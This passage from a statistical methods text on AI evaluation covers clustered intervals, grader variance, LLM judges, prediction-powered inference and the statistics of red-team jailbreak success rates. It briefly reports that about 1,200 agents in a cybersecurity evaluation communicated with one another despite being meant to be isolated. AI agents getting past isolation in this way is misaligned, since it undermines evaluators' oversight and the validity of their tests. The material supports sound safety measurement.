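Here t is the multiplier for G clusters. The first factor is the effective sample size, and the second corrects for the small number of clusters. If the red-teamer with 5 jailbreaks and 20 versions of each succeeds in 10 of her 100 attempts, and ρ is 0.5, then n* is 9.5 × (1.96/2.78)², or about 4.7. The Wilson interval is 0.01 to 0.55, compared with 0.06 to 0.17 if she treats the attempts as independent.

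Anglin also extended her pseudo-count bootstrap to clusters by adding one imaginary person with one success and one failure. For 20 people with about 30 texts each, the results were:

| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|
| Agresti-Coull with effective sample size only | 93.0% |
| Agresti-Coull with n* | 94.7% |
| Cluster bootstrap with an imaginary person | 91.7% |
| Two-stage bootstrap with an imaginary person | 94.7% |

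Without the imaginary person, the cluster bootstrap never reached 95% coverage with 30 texts per person, and its coverage was below 90% with fewer than 20 people.

The apparent contradiction with Indeed's finding that the two-stage bootstrap is too wide comes mostly from the number of clusters. With 20 clusters, a percentile interval is about 9% narrower than the t interval. With Anglin's variances and 30 texts per person, counting the within-person sampling noise twice widens the interval by about 10%, so the two errors happen to cancel. With 3 texts per person, the double counting adds more than 20%, and in that case Anglin found the two-stage bootstrap too conservative and preferred the cluster bootstrap with its imaginary person. An evaluator who uses n* doesn't have to rely on this cancellation but does need an estimate of ρ.

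### When there are only a few sources

Qiu's experiments show how quickly a fixed number of items becomes less informative as the items come from fewer sources. He generated 64 answers to each maths problem with a small open-weight model and treated the whole pool as the ground truth. He then repeatedly drew 100 problems, spread over 100, 50, 20 or 10 templates, with 16 attempts at each problem.

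| Templates × problems per template | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, template bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 percentage points wide in every row, even though the score varied more than three times as much in the last row as in the first. An evaluator could not detect this problem from the interval alone.

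Resampling templates helps a lot but stops working when there are few of them. On SWE-bench, Qiu drew 40 tasks from 8, 4, 2 or 1 repositories, and the repository bootstrap's coverage was 91%, 82%, 53% and 0% respectively. With one repository, every resample contains the same 40 tasks, so the interval is a single point. The ordinary interval, which ignores repositories, still had 83% coverage in that case. When ρ is small and there are only one or two clusters, resampling clusters can be worse than ignoring them.

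#### Why three clusters defeat the bootstrap

Three clusters allow only 10 distinct resamples. The resample that repeats the lowest-scoring cluster three times has probability 1/27, or 3.7%. Since that is more than 2.5%, the lower limit of the 95% percentile interval is the lowest cluster's average. Likewise, the upper limit is the highest cluster's average. If a cluster's average is equally likely to be above or below the target, all three are on the same side a quarter of the time, so the interval misses the target and coverage can't exceed 75%. For two clusters the ceiling is 50%, close to the 53% that Qiu measured.

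The same ceilings apply to BCa, because no percentile can lie beyond the most extreme cluster. Its acceleration, *a*, helps little with three clusters, because it can't exceed 0.07 however skewed the population of sources is.

Bootstrap-t fails in the opposite direction. When a resample contains the same cluster three times, the standard error computed from its clusters is zero and t* is infinite. This happens in 11% of resamples, enough to make both limits infinite. The two-stage bootstrap can produce replicates outside the range of the cluster averages, but only by adding variation from within the existing sources, so it can't account for how different a fourth source might be.

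*Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) used a two-stage bootstrap for comparisons with only five clusters, each a pairing of models. Its intervals were about 1.5 times as wide as those from resampling conversations, which is a clear improvement. But with five clusters, a percentile interval is normally only 63% as wide as the t interval, so these intervals are probably still too narrow.

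Rare outcomes can also make some resamples unusable. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) resampled 20 items with 84 responses each to study how often models complied with harmful requests. In 26 of 1,000 resamples, harmful compliance was too rare to fit the statistical model. The paper dropped those resamples and used a large-sample formula for its main result, but that formula also has problems when there are only 20 items to treat as clusters.

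#### Small-sample corrections

For G clusters, the simplest correction is the t interval with G − 1 degrees of freedom. If the clusters are equal in size and their averages are normally distributed, it has exactly 95% coverage with as few as two clusters. But its multiplier is 4.3 for three clusters and 12.7 for two, so the interval is wide. If the cluster averages are skewed, the interval misses mostly on one side, as described for skewed scores.

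MacKinnon and colleagues warn that this interval becomes unreliable when clusters differ a lot in size, because one large cluster can dominate the score. They suggest a standard error from the cluster jackknife:

SE² = [(G − 1)/G] × Σ(θ̂₍g₎ − θ̂)²

For a mean over equal-sized clusters, the cluster jackknife gives the same standard error as the clustered formula with the G/(G − 1) adjustment. For unequal clusters it tends to be more reliable, though it is occasionally too cautious. BCa uses the same leave-one-cluster-out scores, which are worth reporting because a score that changes sharply when one source is removed depends mostly on that source.

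Another recommended method is the wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps every cluster in every resample. To test a possible value of the mean, the evaluator subtracts it from all the scores, randomly chooses whether to flip the signs of all the differences in each cluster together, and recomputes the t statistic. The interval consists of all the values that this test does not reject. This method usually works better than resampling clusters, but five clusters have only 32 patterns of signs, and reversing every sign in a pattern gives a t statistic of the same size. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/32, or 6.25%. Because this is above 5%, a 95% interval from five clusters can't exclude any value, and the method needs at least six clusters.

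Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model for grouped items in which each cluster has its own success rate, drawn from a distribution around the overall rate. A parameter d controls how similar the clusters are, and the intraclass correlation ρ is 1/(1 + d). They assume before seeing any data that d is probably around 1, which implies only about a 1 in 8,000 chance that ρ is below 0.1. For tasks like those in SWE-bench, where ρ is about 0.03, an evaluator should change this assumption, because a few clusters won't provide enough evidence to override it.

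If every attack fails, ρ cannot be estimated. The cautious solution is to use the number of sources as the sample size, because the zero-count limit for the mean holds for any independent scores between 0 and 1, including cluster averages. If 100 attempts from five jailbreaks all fail, the exact two-sided upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/5), or 0.52. It would be 0.04 if the 100 attempts were independent.

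### Borrowing the correlation from earlier results

Other data may supply the information that a few clusters lack. Qiu estimated ρ on other data, widened the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, and checked the coverage again. For the maths problems, he estimated ρ from templates based on 15 original questions outside the test set. With 10 templates of 10 problems each, the interval becomes √(1 + 9 × 0.74) ≈ 2.8 times as wide. Coverage for the single-attempt success rate rose to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated samples.

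For SWE-bench, he took ρ from the published results of ten other AI systems. Coverage was then 94% to 95%, even when all 40 tasks came from one repository, a case in which the repository bootstrap had failed every time. Using results from three earlier systems worked nearly as well as using results from ten.

The correction did not work for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, which a red team would want to know if an attacker can keep trying. Coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10. The pilot estimates of ρ for this score ranged from 0 to 0.61, so part of the problem is probably that 15 questions are too few.

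The borrowed data and the test data must not contain versions of the same original item. Some of Qiu's templates were easier or harder versions of the same question, and his first analysis put related versions in both the pilot and the test data. Separating them by original question left the single-attempt results unchanged but lowered the estimated ρ for 16 attempts from 0.42 to 0.28. A safety evaluator who paraphrases a few dozen known attacks would also have to separate the paraphrases by original attack.

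ρ also depends on the model. On SWE-bench it ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across most systems, so a borrowed value is right for a typical system and may be wrong for an unusual one. An evaluator with a new kind of safeguard should be wary of a correlation measured on older models.

Earlier results are also useful for planning. Qiu calculated that a test with 100 problems would need 50 templates with two problems each to keep the standard deviation of the maths score below 4 percentage points. With 20 templates, increasing the problems per template from 5 to 10 would reduce the standard deviation by about 2%.

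## Scores that depend on a few graders

Suppose three experts each grade the harm in the same 50 model outputs, giving 150 grades. Statisticians call this a crossed design. Grades of the same output are correlated because some outputs are worse than others, and grades from the same expert are correlated because some experts are stricter. Resampling whole clusters, whether outputs or experts, accounts for only one of these correlations.

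Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, uses a simple model for such data. If sᵢⱼ is the score that grader j gives item i,

sᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average over all items and graders, aᵢ is how far item i lies above it, bⱼ is how lenient or strict grader j is, and εᵢⱼ is everything else. The three parts are independent, with variances σ_I², σ_G² and σ_E². The mean of a full table averages I item effects, G grader effects and I × G residuals, so

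Var(s̄) = σ_I²/I + σ_G²/G + σ_E²/(I × G)

For scores between 0 and 1, suppose the variances are 0.04 for items, 0.01 for graders and 0.03 for residuals. With 50 items and 3 graders, these contribute 0.0008, 0.0033 and 0.0002 to the variance of the mean score. The total is 0.0043, so the standard error is 0.066. Graders account for about three quarters of the total because there are only three of them, even though they differ from one another much less than the items do.

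Grading another 50 outputs would lower the standard error only to 0.062, and no number of outputs could bring it below 0.058. Adding three graders instead, for the same total of 300 grades, would lower it to 0.051.

### When it is right to ignore the graders

An evaluator could average the three grades for each output and resample the 50 averages. The averages have variance 0.04 + 0.03/3 = 0.05 across outputs, so the standard error is √(0.05/50), or 0.032. This is less than half the correct figure for new outputs and new graders, because the graders' leniency shifts all 50 averages by the same amount and so doesn't add to the variance between them. BCa intervals computed from these averages also omit the variation in leniency between graders.

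The smaller figure is right if the claim is only about these three graders, such as "these experts would give outputs of this kind an average harm score of 0.3". It might be enough for a company whose own three-person panel makes every release decision. Readers of a published evaluation will usually take the score as a statement about expert opinion in general, which requires the larger figure, 0.066.

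Comparisons between models are less demanding because, if the same three people grade both models, their general leniency cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Any preference a grader has for one model remains in the difference and needs the same treatment as leniency does here.

### Why no bootstrap is exact

In a crossed design, the data allow an unbiased estimate of the variance of the mean. Let M_I be G times the sample variance of the item averages, M_G be I times the sample variance of the grader averages, and M_E be the residual variance estimated from the table. The estimate is

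(M_I + M_G − M_E) / (I × G)

The subtraction is necessary because residual noise inflates both the item averages and the grader averages, so adding the first two terms counts it twice. But it can make the estimate negative. Suppose two graders each score two items, and the first grader fails only item 1 while the second fails only item 2. Every item average and grader average is then 0.5, so M_I and M_G are zero, M_E is 1, and the estimated variance is −0.25.

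McCullagh (2000), in *Resampling and exchangeable arrays*, proved that no bootstrap that chooses its resamples independently of the scores can correctly estimate the variance of the mean for all crossed data, even with unlimited items and graders. The variance from such a bootstrap is a quadratic function of the scores, and it can never be negative because it is the variance of a set of replicates. But every quadratic formula that converges to the right variance must sometimes be negative.

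His proof does not rule out schemes that inspect the data first. Menzel (2017), in *Bootstrap with Clustering in Two or More Dimensions*, proposes one such scheme, an adaptive bootstrap, but proves that no procedure is uniformly reliable for the mean in such designs.

### Resampling items and graders separately

Owen's pigeonhole bootstrap, which McCullagh had also studied, accepts a small error in exchange for simplicity:

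1. Draw I items with replacement.
2. Separately, draw G graders with replacement.
3. Keep the score for every combination of a drawn item and a drawn grader. If an item comes up twice and a grader three times, their shared score counts six times.
4. Compute the mean, and repeat many times.

With many items and many graders, this method gets the item and grader variance about right but counts the residual variance three times. This makes the interval slightly too wide, or much too wide if the residual variance dominates. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the method is valid in large samples for means and many other statistics.

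Owen was considering data such as Netflix's 100 million film ratings, where the average rating is for a film that has about 56,200 ratings. Resampling individual ratings would understate the variance due to films by roughly that factor, so a mild overestimate of the variance is preferable.

Three graders are too few for this. The bootstrap's usual shortfall in small samples shrinks the grader term to (G − 1)/G, or two thirds, of its proper size. McCullagh's formulas give these average results for the example:

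| Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Resample the 150 grades as if independent | 0.022 |
| Resample items, keep the three graders | 0.032 |
| Resample items and graders separately | 0.059 |
| Correct value for new items and new graders | 0.066 |

The 0.059 comes from averaging the variance over many possible panels, but an evaluator has only one panel. If leniency is normally distributed, the sample variance of three graders' averages is less than a quarter of its true value 22% of the time. When the three graders happen to agree, the interval is short. As with three clusters, all three also have a one-in-four chance of falling on the same side of the true average.

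### What to do with three graders

A mixed model estimates the three variances directly, and these go into the formula for the variance of the mean. The margin also needs a larger multiplier, because three graders give only a rough estimate of the spread among graders. In the example, a standard approximation gives about 3 degrees of freedom and a t multiplier of 3.18, so the margin is 3.18 × 0.066, or 0.21. Resampling only the items would give a margin of 0.06.

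The estimated grader variance can also be zero when the true variance is not, which would happen in about 5% of panels in this example. The software then reports nearly the same standard error as if graders had no effect on scores.

*Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025) fitted a mixed model to scores from three raters. It estimated a rater variance of 0.0014 and an error variance of 2.80, and concluded that the raters were highly consistent. Comparing these variances somewhat understates the effect of rater differences on the average score, because averaging divides the error variance by the number of scores but the rater variance only by three. Three raters also provide little information about how a fourth would score. Even if their leniency could be measured without noise, a 95% interval for its variance would extend to about 40 times the estimate.

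A prior can supply some of the missing information. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from AISI, describes a Bayesian model in which each grader's leniency comes from a normal distribution. The spread of that distribution has a half-Cauchy prior, which favours small values but leaves about a 6% chance of a value more than ten times the median. The model helps when some people graded only a handful of outputs, because it pulls their estimated leniency towards the group average.

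With three graders, the interval's width depends heavily on this prior, so the prior is best based on earlier evaluations with similar graders. If those evaluations had established a variance of 0.01, the margin in the example would be 1.96 × 0.066, or 0.13, instead of 0.21.

The simplest alternative is to show each grader's results separately. For the chemistry experts' grades of Claude Mythos 5.1 (3, 3 and 0), a t interval for the mean would be 2 ± 4.3, which covers the whole scale. The three grades are more informative because they show that one expert disagreed completely with the other two.

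Agreement statistics alone don't show whether graders disagree at random or differ by a constant amount. In an example from Dubois and colleagues, which uses simulated grades from several people and language models, Krippendorff's α, a common measure of agreement, was below zero. This suggests that the graders hardly agreed at all. When the team removed each grader's average leniency, α rose substantially, so most of the disagreement was a constant shift. The difference matters to an evaluator because grading more outputs averages out random disagreement but not a constant shift.

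### Language models as graders

Evaluators often replace human graders with a language model, called a judge. Choosing the judge's settings is then like choosing a grader. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) varied the model, the prompt template and the answer format. AUC here measures how well the ratings separate people with and without depression. The choice of configuration contributed 10.6 times as much variance in AUC as the sampling of participants, and 5.6 times as much in a confirmation sample.

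An evaluator can afford thirty judge configurations more easily than thirty chemists, and two-way resampling becomes reasonable with that many. It measures how much the configurations differ but does not detect an error that they all share.

If every judge misses the same kind of harm, their average harm score is too low, and scoring more outputs only narrows the interval around the wrong number. BCa's bias correction, z₀, does not fix this error because it is calculated from the judges' scores alone.

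#### High agreement can make false findings more likely

The usual safeguard is to check that the judge agrees with human graders on a small sample. Arawjo tested this by simulating groups with no true difference, giving the judge various biases, such as a preference for longer responses, and running ordinary significance tests on the judge's scores. For grades on a short scale, the false-positive rate was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". The rate fell to the intended 5% only when agreement exceeded 0.99.

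This is probably because noise in a judge's scores hides its bias. When a judge tracks human grades closely but slightly favours one group, there is little noise to obscure the false difference, so a significance test detects it. For pass-or-fail scores, higher agreement did reduce the false-positive rate, but it was still about 37% with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81.

Arawjo also found the problem in real data. Six judges from different providers scored 860 student essays on four topics, and he averaged their scores. Agreement with trained human raters was 0.66, which is usually called "substantial". The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for the same essays did not (p = 0.47). The panel overrated one topic by 0.15 points on a 5-point scale and underrated another by 0.06.

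Bias can also hide a real difference. In a simulated test of a writing prompt that made responses better but shorter, the true average improvement was 1.5 points, but a judge that rewarded length measured it as 0.24.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a small set of human labels to measure the judge's bias and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for machine-learning predictions of any kind, including protein structures.

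For example, suppose a judge flags 150 of 1,000 responses as harmful. People then label 50 further responses, chosen at random, and the judge scores those too. Both call 5 of them harmful, the judge alone flags 1, and the people alone flag 3. The calculation has four steps:

1. Average the judge's scores on the 1,000 responses, which gives 0.15.
2. On the 50 labelled responses, average the judge's score minus the human label. This is (1 − 3)/50, or −0.04, so the judge's scores are too low by about 0.04.
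3. Subtract this average from the first one: 0.15 − (−0.04) = 0.19.
4. Compute a standard error that includes the uncertainty in both averages.

With N judged responses and n labelled ones, the 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √( variance of the differences/n + variance of the judge's scores/N )

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores only | 0.15 | 0.13 to 0.17 |
| 50 human labels only | 0.16 | 0.06 to 0.26 |
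| PPI | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.27 |

The judge's own interval is the narrowest and excludes the corrected estimate. The PPI interval is about a fifth narrower than the interval from human labels alone, because the judge's errors vary less than the labels do. In the essay data, a PPI-corrected test found no significant difference between topics (p = 0.31). When Arawjo redrew the human-labelled essays 300 times, the corrected test gave a false positive in 5% of the draws.

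#### When a judge is worth using

For pass-or-fail scores, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives an exact formula for the variance of PPI. The variance of the differences is the judge's error rate minus the square of its bias. In the example, that is 0.08 − 0.0016, or about 0.078, compared with about 0.134 for the human labels. The judge must be much more accurate when harms are rare. If 2% of responses are harmful, the labels have a variance of only about 0.02, so a judge that is wrong on more than about 2% of responses makes the estimate less precise than human labels alone.

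A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's scores by a weight λ, so a poor judge counts for less. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, even when the judge is biased. The best λ is roughly the covariance between judge and human scores divided by the variance of the judge's scores. In the example, it is about 0.73, which gives an estimate of 0.18.

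Arawjo expresses the benefit as a number of extra human labels. If ρ is the correlation between judge and human scores and N is now the total number of items, n labels are worth

n / [ 1 − ρ²(1 − n/N) ]

With 30 labels, 300 items and a ρ² of 0.4, the result is 47, so using the judge is equivalent to having 17 more labels. He recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using.

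#### Choosing the labels at random

PPI works only if the labelled responses resemble the rest, and evaluators usually ensure this by selecting them at random. If people check only the responses that the judge flagged, they won't see the harmful responses that it missed. In the example, evaluators would find that five of every six flags were correct and conclude that the true rate was below 0.15. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that recent extensions of PPI allow earlier results to guide which items get labels, but these extensions need their own formulas.

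The evaluator also has to avoid using these labels to develop the judge. If she rewrites the judge's prompt after looking at its mistakes on the labeled responses, the judge will do better on those responses than on others, and the correction will be too small.

#### The weakness with few labels

PPI++ has to estimate λ from the same scarce labels. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, point out that λ is a regression slope, and estimates of it are very noisy in small samples. They estimated how often language models refuse requests, using a collection of over 50,000 labelled responses, and found that with few labels PPI++ could be less accurate than a plain average of the human labels. Their remedy, ridge regression, adds a constant to the denominator of λ, which keeps λ small unless there is good evidence for a larger value.

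Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that, with normally distributed scores and an unlimited supply of judged items, the correlation between judge and human scores must exceed 1/√(n − 2) for PPI++ to beat n human labels alone. That threshold is 0.35 for 10 labels and 0.24 for 20, which a decent judge can exceed.

A more serious problem is that the usual interval formula treats λ as known and always produces a narrower interval than human labels alone, even when the estimate is less accurate. On protein data with a correlation of 0.81, nominal 95% intervals from 20 labels contained the true value 87% of the time. Mani and colleagues got better coverage by splitting the labels in half, estimating λ on one half and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results.

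Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each model or condition. Even 30 may reveal little about rare harm. If 2% of responses are harmful, a random sample of 30 contains none of them 55% of the time, and those labels then give the correction no information about harm the judge misses.

A related failure occurs when the judge and the people agree on all 50 labels. Every difference is then zero, so the formula assumes the judge never errs, even though the exact interval for zero errors in 50 includes error rates up to 7%. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labelled items for each condition, with the judge erring once in each direction, much as the Agresti-Coull method adds imaginary successes and failures.

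PPI also treats the human labels as correct, so the labellers' leniency carries over into the corrected score. Arawjo leaves a formal treatment of several disagreeing raters to future work. Until one exists, an evaluator who wants the score to represent experts in general can add σ_G²/G to the variance. If one person labelled all 50 responses in the example (G = 1) and the variance between labellers is 0.01 (σ_G²), the standard error rises from 0.04 to 0.11.

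## Red-team attempts that influence one another

Red-teamers usually read each response before they try again, and many stop once an attempt works. An early result can therefore change later attempts or determine whether there are any. Both effects conflict with the ordinary bootstrap, including BCa, which assumes that the attempts are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change how likely the results are.

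### Stopping at the first success

Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.1 and the red-teamer stops at the first success. If that is attempt number T, the attack success rate is 1/T. Its average over many repetitions is

E(1/T) = −p ln(p) / (1 − p) = 0.26

which is more than two and a half times the true rate. One repetition in ten succeeds immediately and gives a rate of 1.

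The bootstrap can't detect this bias. If the first success comes on the fourth attempt, every resample has four results and the replicates centre on 0.25. The four results don't show that the red-teamer would have made a fifth attempt if the fourth had failed. BCa computes z₀ from the same four results, so it can't correct the bias either.

An evaluator who knows the stopping rule can calculate the right interval. The lower limit is the success rate that gives a 2.5% chance of succeeding within four attempts, and the upper limit is the success rate that gives a 2.5% chance of failing the first three. The interval is 0.006 to 0.71. Clopper-Pearson gives 0.006 to 0.81 for one success in four, so it is still valid under this rule but slightly too wide.

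The estimate itself is easier to correct if the red-teamer continues until the rth success, with r at least 2. The unbiased estimate of the success rate is then (r − 1)/(T − 1), where T is now the total number of attempts. If the third success comes on attempt 21, the estimate is 2/20, or 0.10, instead of 3/21, or 0.14.

With several prompts, stopping early can also bias the rate downwards. Suppose half the prompts have a success rate of 0.5 and half a rate of 0.05, so the mean is 0.275. The easy prompts take 2 attempts on average and the hard ones take 20. Dividing all successes by all attempts gives about 2/22, or 0.09. Averaging the separate rates for each prompt gives about 0.43, which is too high. A fixed number of attempts per prompt avoids both errors.

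### Checking the results as they come in

Suppose a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that attacks on a model succeed less than 10% of the time. The model passes if there are no successes in 29 attempts, at most one in 46, or at most two in 61. Each test is valid if she chooses it in advance. But if she starts with 29 attempts and extends the test to 46 and then 61 whenever the model hasn't passed, a model with an attack success rate of exactly 10% passes 9% of the time instead of 5%. If she could keep extending the test forever, that model would eventually pass.

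If she plans three looks at the data, she can allow a third of the 5% error for each, which raises the number of clean attempts required at the first test from 29 to 39. If she wants to look after every attempt, she needs a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one for each sample size. There is at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the target, so she can stop whenever she likes.

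A simple version for scores between 0 and 1 appears in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how models work. It uses Hoeffding's inequality at every sample size n, with an allowed error of

δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

These errors add up to 0.05 over all n, because the sum of 1/n² is π²/6. The interval is the mean plus or minus √[ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)]. After 20 attempts, the margin is 0.50, compared with 0.30 for the ordinary Hoeffding interval.

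Betting gives a narrower sequence for pass-or-fail scores. In the betting bound described earlier, a gambler's final money was unlikely to be large if the proposed rate was right. Ville's inequality, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) uses for monitoring deployed systems, extends this to her money at any time: starting with 1 unit, she has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If she spreads her starting money evenly over all possible success rates, the interval consists of every rate p for which

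P(exactly S successes in n attempts) > 0.05 / (n + 1)

The table compares these intervals with Clopper-Pearson, which assumes a fixed number of attempts.

| 95% interval | 1 success in 20 | 0 successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson, fixed n | 0.001 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.17 |
| Betting, valid at every n | 0.0001 to 0.34 | 0 to 0.26 |
| Hoeffding, valid at every n | 0 to 0.55 | 0 to 0.50 |

With the betting rule, the developer would need 69 attempts without a success, instead of 29, to rule out a success rate of 10%. A fixed budget requires fewer attempts if she can keep to it.

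Switching to Bayesian methods does not automatically solve the problem. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, reports that Bayes factors (a Bayesian measure of evidence) are immune to stopping rules only under specific conditions, contrary to common belief.

### Red-teamers who learn

Suppose a red-teamer makes 20 attempts and five succeed. If the successes are scattered, a success rate of 0.25 is a reasonable summary. If the first 15 attempts fail and the last five all succeed, she has probably found something that works, and her next attempt is likely to succeed too. If the attempts were exchangeable, the chance of all five successes coming last would be 1 in 15,504. The percentile interval is 0.10 to 0.45 in both cases, and the BCa interval is also the same in both, because neither method uses the order of the attempts.

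The block bootstrap is designed for data whose order matters. It keeps neighbouring results together by drawing runs of consecutive results, such as blocks of five attempts, and joining them until the resample is as long as the original. The blocks have to be long enough that results in different blocks are nearly independent, and there have to be many of them. Twenty attempts contain only four separate blocks of five, and a percentile interval from four independent blocks is normally about half as wide as the t interval. Using blocks of two would give ten blocks but would break up most of the dependence.

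The method also assumes that the process behaves the same way throughout, apart from chance. Learning violates this assumption because it raises the success rate over time, and a longer record from the same person would not fix the problem. A resample can put the block of five successes first or include it three times, and neither sequence resembles what another red-teamer would produce.

The red-teamer is a better sampling unit than the single attempt. Suppose eight people each get exactly 20 attempts, work separately, and two of them succeed at least once. The Clopper-Pearson interval for two successes in eight is 0.03 to 0.65. It estimates the chance that a red-teamer of this kind succeeds within 20 attempts, and it requires no model of learning because all the learning happens within a unit. The interval is wide because the 160 attempts provide only eight independent observations.

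The same principle applies to automated agents. *PACE* (2026), a paper on restricting what tool-using agents can do, resamples complete episodes instead of single actions. When several attacks share a task, it resamples whole tasks.

The Hoeffding confidence sequence is still valid when attempts build on earlier ones, but it then covers the average chance of success over the attempts actually made, given what the red-teamer knew before each one. That average describes her campaign and may poorly predict the success rate of anyone else's.

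### Runs that share information

Running many copies of an agent in parallel does not guarantee separate trials. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had communicated with one another, although they were meant to be isolated. Some achieved things they could not have achieved alone.

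If sharing among agents creates an intraclass correlation of only 0.01, a group of 1,200 agents provides about as much information as 92 independent ones. The evaluator can't estimate that correlation from a single connected group, so she has to verify that the runs were isolated, or repeat the whole evaluation and treat each repetition as one observation.

### Success within k attempts

Attackers can usually try more than once, so many papers report the share of prompts on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a common definition of the attack success rate. Stopping at the first success does not affect this rate, because further attempts on that prompt could not change its result.

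If attempts on a prompt are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A rate of 1% per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts.

The average single-attempt rate is not enough to calculate the k-attempt rate for a set of prompts. If the average is 0.1 and all prompts are equally vulnerable, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 65% of the time. If the safeguards always fail on one prompt in ten and never fail on the others, the average is still 0.1, but ten attempts succeed on only 10% of prompts, and a thousand attempts would not raise that figure. For a given average, the k-attempt rate is highest when all prompts are equally vulnerable.

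#### The unbiased estimator

If a prompt has had n attempts with S successes, and n is at least k, an unbiased estimate of its k-attempt rate is

1 − C(n − S, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k attempts that include at least one success. If Example A's 20 attempts were independent tries at one prompt, the estimate for ten attempts would be 0.50, because half of all groups of ten include the one success.

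An alternative is to put the observed rate into the earlier formula, but this gives estimates that are too low on average. Here it gives 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 0.40. If the true single-attempt rate is 0.05, the correct value for ten attempts is also 0.40, but the method's estimates average 0.34 over many samples of 20 attempts.

For one prompt, an interval for p converts directly into an interval for k attempts. The Clopper-Pearson interval for Example A, 0.001 to 0.25, becomes 0.01 to 0.94 for ten attempts. Even if all 20 attempts had failed, the upper limit for ten attempts would be 0.84, which provides little reassurance about an attacker who can make that many.

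When there are many prompts, the evaluator computes the unbiased estimate for each prompt and averages the estimates, treating the prompt as the sampling unit. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on randomness in attack results, instead treats 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each as 5,000 independent trials in Wilson's formula. If all five seeds always gave the same result for a prompt, the correct interval would be about 2.2 times as wide.

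#### Predicting more attempts than the test made

The unbiased estimator of pass@k needs at least k attempts per prompt. To predict pass@k from fewer attempts, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume that the single-attempt success rate p varies across prompts according to a beta distribution. They fit this distribution to the counts of successes and average 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over it. In tests against 10,000 real attempts per prompt, their predictions were more accurate than those of earlier methods.

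Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the same assumption to derive a shortcut. If the k-attempt rate is known for n attempts, then for a larger number N,

rate at N ≈ 1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n/N)^α

where α comes from the fitted beta distribution. With a rate of 60% at 100 attempts and an α of 0.3, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 80%. On 159 harmful requests, their predictions for 1,000 attempts from 100 were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 for using each prompt's observed rate.

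Their confidence interval puts the upper and lower limits for α into this formula but treats the rate at n as exact. If the target is all prompts of this kind, the interval should also include the uncertainty from sampling these 159 requests. The beta distribution also implies that every prompt eventually fails, so it can't represent a mixture of prompts that sometimes fail and prompts that never do.

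Kazdan and colleagues exclude attempts adapted in response to earlier ones, since their model gives each prompt a fixed success rate. But they let earlier results determine which prompt gets the next attempt, concentrating on the prompts with the fewest successes. This doesn't bias their fit the way adapting the attempts would, because choosing which prompt to try doesn't change any prompt's success rate.

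### Comparing attack success rates

Differences in the number of attempts can make a comparison meaningless even if both intervals are correct. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study in which one attack method scored 89% using the best of 392 responses per prompt, while another scored 31% using a single response. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts would succeed 98% of the time. The two scores therefore estimate different quantities.

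They also show that a setting such as temperature can change the k-attempt rate without changing the single-attempt rate much. On 100 prompts, the single-attempt rate for Llama 2 models stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

Rankings can reverse too. Feng and colleagues found that the weaker of two methods on the first attempt was ahead by the fifteenth. In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues on 50 requests, one method led another by 32 percentage points when it was allowed up to 25 responses and the other had one. When both were allowed five, it trailed by 50 points. (The change also reduced the number of separate searches the first method made, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.)

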